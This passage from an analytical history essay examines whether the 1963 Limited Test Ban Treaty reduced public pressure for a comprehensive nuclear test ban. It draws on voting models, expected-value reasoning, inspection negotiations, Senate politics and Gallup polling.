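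The American sociologist David Meyer offers a more directly relevant theory in "Protest Cycles and Political Process" (1993) and in earlier work on the nuclear freeze campaign. In the early 1980s, that campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In Meyer's account, moderate supporters of arms control prefer to work through officials, legislators and expert bodies. When a government shuts them out or adopts a policy that alarms them, they take their case to the public, and protest grows because respectable people now back it. The government then makes a limited concession, such as opening talks. The moderates regain access and return to ordinary politics, leaving too few radicals to press for more.

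The freeze campaign shows that a concession may need very little substance to relieve pressure. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a heavily qualified freeze resolution, and within weeks it voted money for the new MX missile. If the 1963 test ban treaty followed the same course, moderates and radicals should have split over whether it was enough. Boyer's account of SANE, the largest American test ban organisation, does not fit this well. SANE split in 1960 over whether to exclude communists and again in 1967 over its links with the militant wing of the movement against the Vietnam War.

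### Levy's voting model

Economists have a similar dispute over whether a free-trade agreement between two countries helps or hinders free trade among all countries. Levy (1997), in *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements*, used a voting model to show how a two-country agreement could block a wider one. His model is the most exact version of the safety-valve argument, though he was not writing about weapons.

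In the model, people own labour and capital in different proportions. Trade gives all of them a wider choice of goods, but it also changes wages and the return on capital, which helps some and hurts others. Everyone knows how each agreement would affect them and votes accordingly, with a simple majority deciding. Voters can be ranked by how much capital they own relative to their labour, so the result matches the preference of the median voter in that ranking. The country votes first on a two-country agreement and later on a worldwide one.

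Let U₀ be the median voter's welfare with no agreement, Uₚ with the partial one and U_F with the full one. If nobody offers the partial agreement, the full one passes whenever U_F > U₀. Once the partial agreement is in force, voters compare the full agreement with the partial one, so the full one passes only if U_F > Uₚ. If Uₚ > U_F > U₀, the country adopts the partial agreement and then rejects a full one that it would have accepted had it come first. Levy found this most likely for trade agreements between two countries with similar proportions of capital and labour, because their agreement brings more choice of goods with little disturbance to wages.

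The model also implies that a partial agreement can never help a full agreement pass. Suppose the full agreement would fail at the start because U_F < U₀. The partial agreement passes only if Uₚ > U₀. The full agreement then has to beat Uₚ, which is even higher than U₀.

The argument can be applied to testing with only three equal groups of voters. The numbers here are invented and show how much each group gains or loses compared with having no treaty.

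| Group | Partial test ban | Comprehensive test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmers, who want to end the arms race | +4 | +8 |
| Moderates, who fear fallout but want some weapons testing | +4 | +3 |
| Hawks, who oppose any limit | −1 | −5 |

A comprehensive ban would beat no treaty by two groups to one, and so would a partial ban. But once the partial ban is in force, only the disarmers gain by going further, so a comprehensive ban loses by two groups to one. The moderates have not been deceived. They would have accepted a ban on underground tests to get rid of fallout, but the partial ban already does that.

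In this example, the disarmers could join the hawks to defeat the partial ban and then win the vote on the comprehensive one. But if that second vote never takes place, they will have helped to prolong the fallout.

The model fits arms control badly. A US treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so the deciding senator is more hawkish than the median, and a comprehensive ban might have failed in 1963 however much the public feared fallout. Moscow also had to agree, and voters did not decide Soviet policy. The model also assumes fixed payoffs, but in an arms race the value of a partial agreement may fall as both sides build up what it permits, until voters who were content with it start to want more.

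A deeper difficulty is that everyone in the model already knows what each agreement will bring. Nobody learns whether the other side cheats, or comes to trust it more or less. The model leaves out Kennedy's "confidence and experience", so its result that a partial agreement never helps comes largely from its assumptions. Economists who make different assumptions can get the opposite result. In "A Domino Theory of Regionalism" (1993), Richard Baldwin argued that exporters left outside a trade bloc lose business and push their governments to join, so a small agreement grows.

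Levy's voters are also better informed than the people Stone describes. They compare the two agreements and prefer the smaller, whereas Stone's public stopped thinking about underground testing without ever having weighed it up and approved of it. That might make Stone's public easier to win back if something reminded it of the danger.

### A movement that won

A movement may also fade because it got what it asked for. If most people who opposed testing wanted only clean milk, the treaty gave it to them, and there was no wider demand for it to weaken. Stone's own emphasis on hypochondria suggests this. Boyer, who regrets the apathy that followed, concedes that the loss of fear had "a certain rational basis". Fear of nuclear war depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have, and after 1963 their use seemed less likely even as the arsenals grew.

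SANE campaigned on testing, but the speakers at its rally in New York in May 1960 called for an end to the nuclear arms race, so its leaders plainly wanted more than an end to fallout. It is much less certain whether the millions who agreed with them about fallout also agreed about missiles, and answers to a question about testing cannot settle that.

A defender of the safety-valve view can accept all this and still argue that the disarmers needed the worried parents, whatever the parents' reasons, and lost their support because of the treaty. But the parents would have helped win a deeper agreement only if they had held out for one, and people who cared mainly about fallout had good reason to accept the first treaty that stopped it. Refusing the partial ban would also have meant more open-air tests, and relying on their fallout to keep up public pressure, for as long as negotiations for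 a complete ban went on.

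## Whether a deeper agreement was available in 1963

Whether more years of fallout would have been a price worth paying depends on how likely a complete ban was. Let b be the worth of the partial agreement in itself and B the worth of the deeper one. Let q₀ be the chance of reaching the deeper agreement without the partial one, and q₁ the chance of reaching it with the partial one in force. Holding out is worth q₀B on average and signing is worth b + q₁B, so signing is right if

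b + (q₁ − q₀)B > 0

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the partial agreement is worth b = 10 and a deeper one B = 100. If signing lowers the chance of a deeper agreement from q₀ = 0.05 to q₁ = 0.02, the expected loss is 3 and signing still comes out ahead by 7, so an agreement can be a safety valve and still be worth signing. If signing lowers the chance from 0.30 to 0.10, the expected loss is 20, and signing is a mistake with a net value of −10.

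A partial treaty can at most reduce the chance of a deeper one from q₀ to zero, so the loss cannot exceed q₀B. If q₀ is less than b/B, which is one in ten in these examples, signing is right however much pressure the treaty releases. Critics of the 1963 test ban therefore have to show both that the treaty calmed the public and that a comprehensive ban had a fair chance to begin with.

The formula is simplified, because a deeper agreement would replace the partial one and b should count only until then. Correcting this changes the two results only to +6.8 and −11. The chances also need a time limit, because almost any agreement is likely if one waits long enough. Ten years is a reasonable limit.

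### The dispute over inspections

To enforce a comprehensive ban, governments needed a way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 reported that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. American air force analysts then studied underground tests from that autumn and concluded that small earthquakes were much more frequent than the experts had thought, so more events would need on-site inspection. The analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but Burr and Montford explain that the analysis was so secret that nobody discovered the error for years.

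The best chance of a deeper agreement may have come in the spring of 1960, three years before the treaty, when the negotiators came close to one. They had agreed to ban every test except small underground ones, and to suspend those for a time. Only the length of that suspension and the yearly number of inspections remained unsettled. The heads of government might have settled both at their summit in Paris, but it collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

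Under Kennedy the argument narrowed to the number of inspections a year. The two sides' positions moved as follows:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 to mid-1962 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November 1961 |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10; Kennedy privately allows his negotiator to settle for 5 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
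| 15 July 1963 | No number proposed | None |

The American figures were based on one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists thought their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 inspections, while the Americans thought it might have 100, which would mean 20. The American demand fell as Project Vela, the Pentagon's research programme on detecting tests, found fewer small shocks on Soviet territory than previously estimated. Moscow took the same findings as proof that inspections were unnecessary. Some Americans were also losing patience with their government's position. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

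Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, saying that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. He dropped his refusal of all inspections and offered two or three a year. In a second letter, on 7 January, he said he still thought inspection unnecessary and was agreeing to it only to get a treaty. Kennedy regarded inspections as a way to catch cheating, so he thought the number had to depend on how many suspicious events there were, while Khrushchev regarded them as a political concession he had already made.

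He also believed that the Americans had asked for this number. According to Khrushchev, the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov on 30 October that Washington would accept two to four inspections. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that there must have been a misunderstanding and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Kennedy had hoped that Moscow would raise its offer in return for this cut in the American demand.

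After Kuznetsov repeated the claim in Geneva, Dean (1963) gave his own account in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. He said that in late October he had answered "emphatically no" to two or three inspections, but had added that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable once they accepted the principle. When they met again on 7 November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number, and Dean explained that he meant something nearer eight to ten than two or three. Kuznetsov answered that in that case there could be no agreement.

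Dean gave his account four months later, while defending himself against a charge of bad faith. The interpreter, Alexander Akalovsky, supported him, but Burr and Montford found no American record of the October conversation. Dean's version still suggests how an honest mistake could have happened. A Soviet diplomat who heard the words "small" and "reasonable" just after the Cuban crisis might well have reported to Moscow that three inspections would be enough.

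### What three inspections could catch

The gap between three and seven inspections affected the chance of catching a cheat, though it looks small enough for two determined leaders to close. *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, contains CIA head John McCone's notes on a White House meeting. McNamara accepted that there were about 60 suspicious events a year and thought six, or eight to ten, inspections would rule out significant cheating. Supporters of the ban reasoned that a government would need a series of tests to learn anything useful.

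Suppose that six of the 60 events in a year were secret tests, that inspectors picked their sites at random, and that an inspection always exposed a test. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of catching at least one of the six. Five would have a 42% chance, seven 54% and ten 68%. In practice, intelligence reports would have guided the inspectors, so the true odds were probably better. A government might also be unwilling to run even a one-in-four risk of public exposure. Khrushchev had argued in 1959 that a few inspections would have a "sobering effect" on anyone tempted to cheat.

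At the same White House meeting Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow, said the Soviets would never go above five inspections. Five was the lowest number Kennedy had authorised, so a deal was conceivable. But the Soviet negotiators showed no interest in more than three. Ten meetings in January ended when the Soviet side moved the talks back to the larger conference in Geneva. American officials thought Moscow still wanted a treaty and hoped other countries would press Washington to lower its demands, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

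Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again in April. In a joint letter, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they suggested a single quota to cover several years, from which each side could draw as needed, but gave no total. A newspaper report of 26 April, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cited anonymous sources and put the offer at 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. If that report was right, the West had come within about one inspection a year of the Soviet figure.

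The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota before discussing details, while the West first wanted to know how an inspection would work. Dean recalled that the Soviets had offered "invitational" inspections, in wording that left unclear whether a team would have the right to go in. Three inspections that Moscow could refuse would have been worth very little, and a compromise on five inspections might have collapsed over this question.

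### The Joint Chiefs and the Senate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff would have opposed a comprehensive ban even with more inspections, because their main objection was that the Soviet Union could secretly conduct underground tests too small for anyone to detect from outside the country. They expected it to do so while the United States obeyed the treaty. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, sent McNamara these reasons in April 1963 (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, 1963). The Chiefs wanted any ban to permit tests below a size threshold, and they considered a ban without one contrary to the national interest. They repeated the objection in June.

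A two-thirds vote in the Senate would have been hard to win against the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs would have doomed a treaty by testifying against it. The vote on the limited treaty gives some idea of the margin. It needed 66 of the 99 votes cast and got 80, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides over a ban on underground tests. Henry Jackson, a leading Democrat on defence, was sceptical even of the limited version. In May 1963 Thomas Dodd and Hubert Humphrey had gathered 34 senators behind a resolution in favour of a treaty, but it called for a ban only on tests in the atmosphere and under water.

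Nobody voted on a comprehensive ban in 1963, so the claim that it would have failed is an inference, though a strong one. One piece of evidence against it comes from McCone's notes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). According to the notes, McNamara told colleagues on 17 April that publicity had hardened opposition in Congress, but that he did not think the opposition was very strong. However, McNamara was the ban's firmest supporter in the room, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, seemed lukewarm.

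The Chiefs changed their minds about a limited ban. In April they had insisted on testing "in all environments", but by August they accepted a treaty that banned testing in three of the four. Kennedy won their support by promising vigorous underground testing. He had nothing similar to offer them for a comprehensive ban, which would have forbidden those tests.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American warheads, also objected to a test ban because it wanted to keep Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for public works such as a second Panama canal. Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff pointed out that a canal would take dozens or hundreds of explosions, which no test ban could allow. McCone told the April meeting that the government had to choose between Plowshare and a ban, and most of those present agreed.

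There were also possible agreements between the limited ban and a comprehensive one. American officials discussed allowing each side a quota of underground tests, but a quota would have raised the same difficulty of telling tests from earthquakes. A ban on only large underground tests would have been easier to enforce, since distant instruments could recognise large explosions much more reliably, and it would have met the Chiefs' demand for some legal testing. The two governments agreed to roughly this in 1974. Neither the Western plan for Moscow nor Khrushchev's proposal of July 1963 included such a ban, and critics of the treaty might have a better case for this option than for a comprehensive ban.

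### Khrushchev's turn to a limited ban

Moscow had repeatedly refused a limited ban, which Eisenhower proposed in April 1959 and Kennedy and Macmillan proposed in September 1961 and August 1962. In November 1961 the Soviet Union offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and to suspend underground tests indefinitely, without inspections. Washington and London turned this down because they could not check whether underground testing had stopped.

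On 21 June 1963, three weeks before the Moscow talks, Kennedy asked his advisers whether the British had changed their minds about the need for inspections (Seaborg, *Office Diary*, 1963). Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had spent that morning in a meeting to plan a series of atmospheric tests for 1964. The plans were a precaution, since Kennedy had promised on 10 June not to test in the atmosphere unless others did, but the tests might have gone ahead if the Moscow talks had failed.

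At the end of June the American and British governments agreed that their envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, would first try for a comprehensive ban and, if that failed, for a limited one. On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev accused the West of using inspections as a cover for spying and proposed a ban on all but underground tests. When the envoys raised a comprehensive ban at their first meeting with him on 15 July, he withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections. He compared their assurances about espionage to a cat's promise to eat the mice but not the bacon. Kimball and Boese report that Carl Kaysen, a member of the American team, tried to reach the Soviet geophysicists he knew, who were the experts on underground testing, but none answered.

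Khrushchev had reason to fear inspectors. In his memoirs he wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Late in 1962 the KGB had arrested Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had given the West important information about Soviet strategic forces. American officials had also hoped since Eisenhower's time that inspection would open up Soviet society to outside observers.

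By July Khrushchev also had less need for a comprehensive ban. Talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties opened in Moscow on 5 July and went badly. Harriman thought that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China as the one country refusing to cooperate on an emotional question. The wife of Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the American ambassador that the treaty would help to "call [Beijing] to account" when China tested its first bomb. A limited ban served this purpose without requiring the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, and Khrushchev thought it also satisfied world opinion.

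From December until some time in the spring, Khrushchev offered a comprehensive ban with three inspections a year, and Kennedy refused it. Western governments rejected this deeper agreement partly because they thought a poorly verified ban would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

### Khrushchev's wider proposals

Besides his complaint about underground testing, Stone argued in The New York Review of Books that Khrushchev was ready for a broad settlement in July 1963 and that Kennedy took the test ban and ignored the rest. Stone wrote that Kennedy got "a hard and narrow bargain" and that "it must be assumed that this is all he wanted".

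Khrushchev asked for more than a test ban. He wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He hoped to freeze or reduce military budgets and suggested that each side cut its troops in Germany. He also proposed that each alliance post inspectors at the other's airfields and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack. On 26 July, the day after the negotiators finished, he told Soviet newspapers that the test ban did not end the arms race and that the two sides should now go further.

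Khrushchev got very little of what he wanted in Moscow. Kennedy had instructed Harriman to keep the non-aggression pact separate from the test ban. In the final communiqué, the three governments promised only to inform their allies and consult them about continuing to discuss the pact. The communiqué mentioned only a "brief exchange of views" on other measures to relax tension. Stone pointed out that Kennedy could at least have agreed to a sentence promising wider arms talks, which would have been a small concession.

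Some of Khrushchev's proposals would not have gone deeper than a test ban. A non-aggression pact would have limited no weapons, and the members of both alliances that belonged to the United Nations had already promised in its Charter not to attack anyone. The State Department thought the pact would divide NATO because it seemed to accept the partition of Germany, which the West German government refused to do. Cuts in budgets and troops would have mattered more, and both sides announced some over the next year without a treaty. The inspection posts are harder to judge, because Khrushchev offered to have Western officers at his airfields while refusing to let even one team look for a secret test. He may have thought that fixed posts would reveal less than inspectors who could choose where to go, or he may have made an offer he expected the West to refuse.

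Documents unavailable to Stone in 1970 weaken his interpretation of Kennedy's position on testing. Kennedy had privately agreed to go as low as five inspections, and his envoys asked for a comprehensive ban before they settled for a partial one. In July 1962 McNamara had advised him that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, because it was ahead in weapons design and a ban would slow both sides. The documents support Stone on Europe, since the Americans planned from the start only to listen politely to Khrushchev's other proposals.

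Kennedy wanted more than a test ban from the meeting, but not the same things as Khrushchev. The April letter proposed moving quickly from the test ban to an agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons. Harriman also had instructions to find out whether Moscow would join in action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take this up. The test ban was the main item for both leaders. Stone was probably right that Kennedy missed a chance to begin talks on missiles, but those talks might have failed, as the American freeze proposal of January 1964 did.

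### Estimating the chance

For a comprehensive ban to succeed in 1963, the two governments had to agree on inspections and the Senate had to approve the result. On the record above, one might put the chance of agreement on inspections at one in five and the chance of Senate approval at one in three, which makes q₀ one in fifteen, or about 7%. Someone who trusts Khrushchev's December offer and thinks Kennedy could have persuaded the Senate might put each chance at one in two, which makes q₀ 25%. These are judgements, and the higher estimate is probably too high because allowing fewer inspections made Soviet agreement more likely but Senate approval less likely.

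The years after 1963 should count too, since campaigners who held out would have tried again. Seismology was improving, which weakened the case for inspections. But Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and two days later China exploded its first bomb. A comprehensive ban would then have been harder to negotiate, and one already in force would have come under severe strain. American officials had wanted a right of withdrawal so that the United States could leave if Chinese testing made it no longer want the treaty. These events lower B as well as q₀, because a ban that its parties soon abandoned would have been worth much less than one that lasted.

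If a comprehensive ban was worth ten times as much as the limited one, and the chance of getting it without the limited treaty was 7%, signing was right whatever happened to public pressure afterwards. If the chance was 25%, signing was right unless the treaty cut it below 15%. Critics can reply that a comprehensive ban was worth far more, because it might have prevented a generation of new warheads. If it was worth 50 times as much as the limited ban, signing was a mistake if the treaty lowered the chance by more than two percentage points, which is possible even if the chance started at 7%.

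The value of the limited treaty is also uncertain. A tentative 2001 US government study, which Burr and Montford cite, concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Another decade of open-air testing could have done comparable harm. But the treaty deserves credit only for preventing tests that would otherwise have taken place, and Kennedy had already promised not to resume atmospheric testing first. The 1958 moratorium had rested on similar promises, however, and the Soviet Union ended it in 1961 with one day's notice.

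## What happened to public pressure after the test ban

Much of the evidence that the 1963 treaty calmed the public comes from the historian Boyer. The share of Americans who listed war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965, and soon afterwards war disappeared from the list. Magazines began printing many more articles on nuclear weapons in 1954, but printed far fewer after 1963. Science fiction writers also turned to other subjects.

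The organisations declined too. The Student Peace Union, founded in Chicago in 1959, had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. In the spring of 1964 only 25 came, and the union disbanded. At the University of Wisconsin, a student group that opposed nuclear testing dropped the subject in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. SANE survived, but in July 1966 disarmament, nuclear tests and proliferation together made up the ninth item on its board's agenda, and almost everything else concerned Vietnam. In 1969 it removed the word "Nuclear" from its name.

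The fall from 64% to 16% may exaggerate the change. Boyer cites two books for these figures, a study of Americans' hopes and fears and a collection of Gallup polls, so the percentages may come from different questions. People probably mention war more readily when asked what they fear for their country than when asked to name its main problem. Interest clearly fell, since editors, columnists and activists all remarked on it at the time, but perhaps by less than 48 points.

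### Boyer's explanations

Boyer finds two explanations for the decline in public concern after 1963 insufficient. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had interviewed Hiroshima survivors, thought that people living with the prospect of annihilation numb themselves to it. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors for shaping public opinion. Boyer objects that both influences were present throughout the 1950s, when concern was rising, so neither can explain the later decline. He offers five explanations of his own, only some of which can be traced to the treaty.

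He first attributes the decline in public pressure to the appearance of progress. The test ban and the treaties that followed suggested that governments were dealing with the danger, even as both arsenals grew. That impression came partly from the 1963 treaty, but also from the general thaw between Washington and Moscow and from SALT I.

A clearer effect of the treaty was that the nuclear danger felt less immediate. Once testing moved underground, television had no mushroom clouds to film, and they became pictures in history textbooks. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank wrote in 1967 that missiles "cannot be seen, felt, tasted, or smelled". But the treaty was not the only cause. Memories of Hiroshima were fading, and the government had begun to play down civil defence, after distributing 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet during Kennedy's first year or so in office. Public interest in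 the danger from past tests also faded before the danger did, so people seem to have responded more to the end of the tests than to the contamination itself. Debris from the tests of 1961 and 1962 went on falling from the stratosphere, and strontium-90 in American milk peaked only around 1963 and 1964.

Boyer's next two explanations have little to do with the treaty. The first is enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power, which Eisenhower had promoted since 1953 and which Seaborg, at the Atomic Energy Commission, advertised as a source of cheap electricity and medical wonders. The second is that nuclear strategy had become a subject for specialists at research institutes, whose conclusions were reassuring. In a 1967 speech, McNamara explained that each side's ability to destroy the other after suffering a first strike would deter both from attacking. Many people took this to mean that large arsenals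 were safe. The speech came too late to explain the empty convention of 1964, but it may help explain why interest stayed low.

Finally, Boyer points to the Vietnam War and the New Left, the student radicalism of the 1960s. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63% of respondents mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. The treaty did not cause the war, but it may have freed activists for other causes. By 1962 thousands of students had abandoned SANE's newspaper advertisements and private access to officials in favour of marches, and that February 5,000 of them went to Washington to oppose testing and the arms race. Todd Gitlin, who helped lead that protest, was president of Students for a Democratic Society by 1963. When its members went to organise poor neighbourhoods, they found residents cared more about garbage collection than about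 the arms race.

### Cuba, the treaty, civil rights and Vietnam

The Cuban crisis ended in October 1962, the treaty followed in August 1963, and the war in Vietnam escalated in February 1965. If one of these events was the main cause of the change in opinion, the change should start at about that date. Smith's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003) reprints several series of Gallup polls that cover the period, though with gaps.

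| Date | Recent events | Expected a world war within five years | Thought a peaceful settlement with Russia possible | Foreign affairs as a share of answers on the top problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Berlin crisis; Soviet tests resume | 53% | – | – |
| December 1962 | Cuban crisis settled | – | 61% | 61% |
| April 1963 | Letters on inspections | 24% | – | – |
| June 1963 | Hotline; Moscow talks announced | – | 48% | – |
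| August 1963 | Test ban signed | – | 44% | – |
| March 1964 | Test ban in force | – | 47% | 28% |
| June 1964 | Civil rights bill in Congress | – | – | 20% |
| June 1965 | Escalation in Vietnam | 34% | – | – |
| August 1965 | Escalation in Vietnam | – | – | 57% |

Fear of war had fallen by more than half before the negotiators met in Moscow. In April 1963 only 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. The treaty came too late to have caused this drop, which was probably due to the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis. Pollsters did not ask the question again until June 1965, so fear may have dropped further after the treaty and then risen with the fighting in Vietnam.

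The August 1963 poll bears most directly on the claim that the treaty persuaded people that governments had the problem under control. Gallup interviewed people from 15 to 20 August, starting ten days after the signing, and found confidence in a settlement with Moscow four points lower than in June. That drop is barely more than chance would produce in samples of this size. At the least, the treaty did not make Americans noticeably more hopeful about the Soviet Union.

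Americans did pay less attention to foreign affairs after the treaty. The share of answers naming foreign affairs as the top problem fell by more than half between December 1962 and March 1964, almost a year before the escalation in Vietnam. Vietnam therefore cannot explain why attention to nuclear weapons first declined, but it helps explain why that attention did not recover, because when Americans began worrying about foreign affairs again, their concern was Vietnam rather than nuclear war.

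Both the treaty and the climax of the civil rights movement came during that decline in attention. In September 1963, when the Senate approved the test ban, 52% of Americans named race relations as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Race Relations as the Nation's Most Important Problem*. This was a few weeks after the March on Washington, and it is the highest figure Gallup has recorded for race. At least a quarter still named race in several surveys over the next year. Because the question asks about the top problem, someone who feared nuclear war as much as before might have stopped naming it. Magazine editors also had to choose among subjects. Neither measure can show how much of the decline in concern came from relief at the treaty and how much from the arrival of a more urgent issue.

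Some evidence favours the second explanation. In 1959, the year of Boyer's 64%, between 19% and 31% of Americans expected a world war within five years. In June 1965, 34% did. Americans considered war at least as likely as before, but fewer named it as a problem. If the treaty had worked by reassuring people, the share expecting war should have fallen too.

Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, gives another reason to doubt that one treaty could have had a large effect. He compared 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 with the amount of hostile and conciliatory news on the front page of *The New York Times*. Expectations of war mostly followed the hostility of the previous two months. Soviet conciliation lowered them only if it lasted about four months, and a burst of it in the ten days before a poll was associated with slightly more fear, as though people suspected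 a trick. The exchange of gestures from June to October 1963, which included the test ban, was long enough to matter, and Mueller remarks that a cold warrior might call its effect being "lulled into complacency". His statistics end in 1963 because pollsters almost stopped asking the question, which itself suggests declining interest.

Americans had also come to fear China more than Russia. In 1961, 49% thought Russia would be the greater threat to world peace by 1970, and 32% thought China would. By the end of 1964, after China's first nuclear test, 59% chose China and 20% Russia. China had not joined the 1963 treaty, so another agreement with Moscow would have done little about the threat it posed.

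Outside the United States, the movement kept growing for a while after the treaty. *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998), a chapter by the historian Lawrence Wittner, estimates that 200,000 people in 13 countries joined antinuclear marches in the spring of 1962, and that half a million in 20 countries did so in 1964, after the treaty had entered into force. The average per country rose from about 15,000 to 25,000, so the increase did not come only from new countries. This growth suggests that the treaty alone did not make campaigners stop, although American student groups did shrink in 1964. The campaign almost vanished in the late 1960s.

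Wittner's later talk, *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), gives three reasons for the decline in public pressure. Activists were tired after a decade of campaigning, the test ban and détente convinced many of them that the nuclear crisis was over, and Vietnam and other causes drew them away. Wittner does not rank these reasons. The treaty probably mattered more to activists, who followed negotiations closely, than to the public as a whole.

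### Whether the public had pressed for a ban

The safety-valve view assumes strong public pressure to release in 1963. Stone believed that fallout had led most of the public to support the campaign. Graham (1989) largely disagrees in *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral dissertation that reviews more than 500 surveys on nuclear weapons and foreign policy. Between 1946 and 1963, an average of 60% of Americans supported continued nuclear testing and 28% opposed it. A majority opposed American atmospheric tests in only one survey, taken in 1960 during the moratorium. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, 89% supported Kennedy's decision to do the same.

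Americans also supported a test ban, provided the Soviet Union accepted it too. The political scientist Eugene Rosi, who studied the polls in the 1960s, noticed that people answered questions about testing and about a ban differently, but still thought their opinions were volatile. Graham argues that these opinions were fairly stable and that earlier writers had confused two questions. Most people wanted to keep testing as long as the other side might test, and wanted both sides to stop if they could agree on it. Boyer's figure of 77% in favour of continuing the moratorium in late 1959 fits this, because the Soviet Union was then observing it.

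Few people felt strongly about either question. When interviewers asked for the most important issue without suggesting answers, between 1% and 5% named nuclear testing. When they showed people a list or asked directly how interested they were, an average of 34% expressed interest. Campaigners did teach the public about fallout. The share who knew something specific about it rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, which Graham calls the largest gain in knowledge on any nuclear issue. But support for testing hardly changed as people learned, and Graham concludes that fallout played only a limited part in government decisions.

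Graham also partly blames the campaigners for the limited treaty. He argues that they obscured the strong support for an agreement with Moscow by pressing for a moratorium and stressing fallout, and that Kennedy learned of that support only after he had decided to settle for a limited ban. This account of Kennedy's choice is less persuasive than Graham's figures, and the charge against the campaigners seems unfair, given that Khrushchev's withdrawal of his inspection offer and the Joint Chiefs' opposition did not depend on American polls.

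If Graham is right that the majority never mobilised, the treaty could not have demobilised it, but it could still have reduced the pressure on officials. Graham found that political leaders usually mistake the views of the politically active for those of the public. When the student groups collapsed and SANE turned to Vietnam, officials would have heard less about a comprehensive ban, regardless of how many people still favoured one.

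### An experiment on mild measures

Experimenters can offer a mild measure to some people and not to others, which nobody could do with the test ban. "Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax" (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments of this kind. Some participants considered only a carbon tax. Others also considered a scheme that would enrol households in renewable electricity unless they opted out, and they could support both measures. Support for the tax was lower when the mild scheme was available, including in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. The researchers think the scheme gave false hope of solving the problem cheaply, because the effect disappeared when they told participants how little it would achieve. This is good evidence that a partial remedy can reduce support for a stronger one, but the participants spent only a few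 minutes on hypothetical choices and had no adversary to negotiate with. Nobody measured whether they would have campaigned for a tax. Kennedy had also told the public plainly what the test ban would not do, which should have weakened any such effect.

### Missile defence in 1969

The dispute over anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) is a useful test of whether protest affected governments, because it happened when most Americans were paying no attention to nuclear weapons. In 1967 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, was surprised by how little public concern there was about ABMs, for or against. That year Johnson's government announced a system that would put nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. As the army chose sites around Boston, Chicago and Seattle, residents protested, with help from local scientists. In March 1969 Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities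 to protect missile silos instead, beginning in thinly populated states such as North Dakota. In August the Senate let the programme continue only because the vice president broke a tie.

That same year, 2% of Americans named nuclear war among the main problems. A small number of organised people could therefore have a large influence even when most people were not frightened. The protests also support Boyer's point about immediacy, since warheads in the suburbs alarmed people who had not been alarmed by the growth of the arsenals.

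Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) examines how protest affected American arms control policy from the test ban to the Reagan years. Knopf argues that protest helped bring American governments into negotiations in several ways. Presidents worried about elections, members of Congress became readier to vote against weapons, and officials who already wanted talks gained arguments against their colleagues. The effect on Congress fits the ABM dispute well, because a president who might lose the money for a weapon has good reason to trade it away. But Knopf was mainly explaining decisions to seek talks, and a government can open talks to satisfy protesters without intending to reach an agreement. Protest was also not always necessary, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, when the antinuclear movement was weak.

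### The freeze campaign

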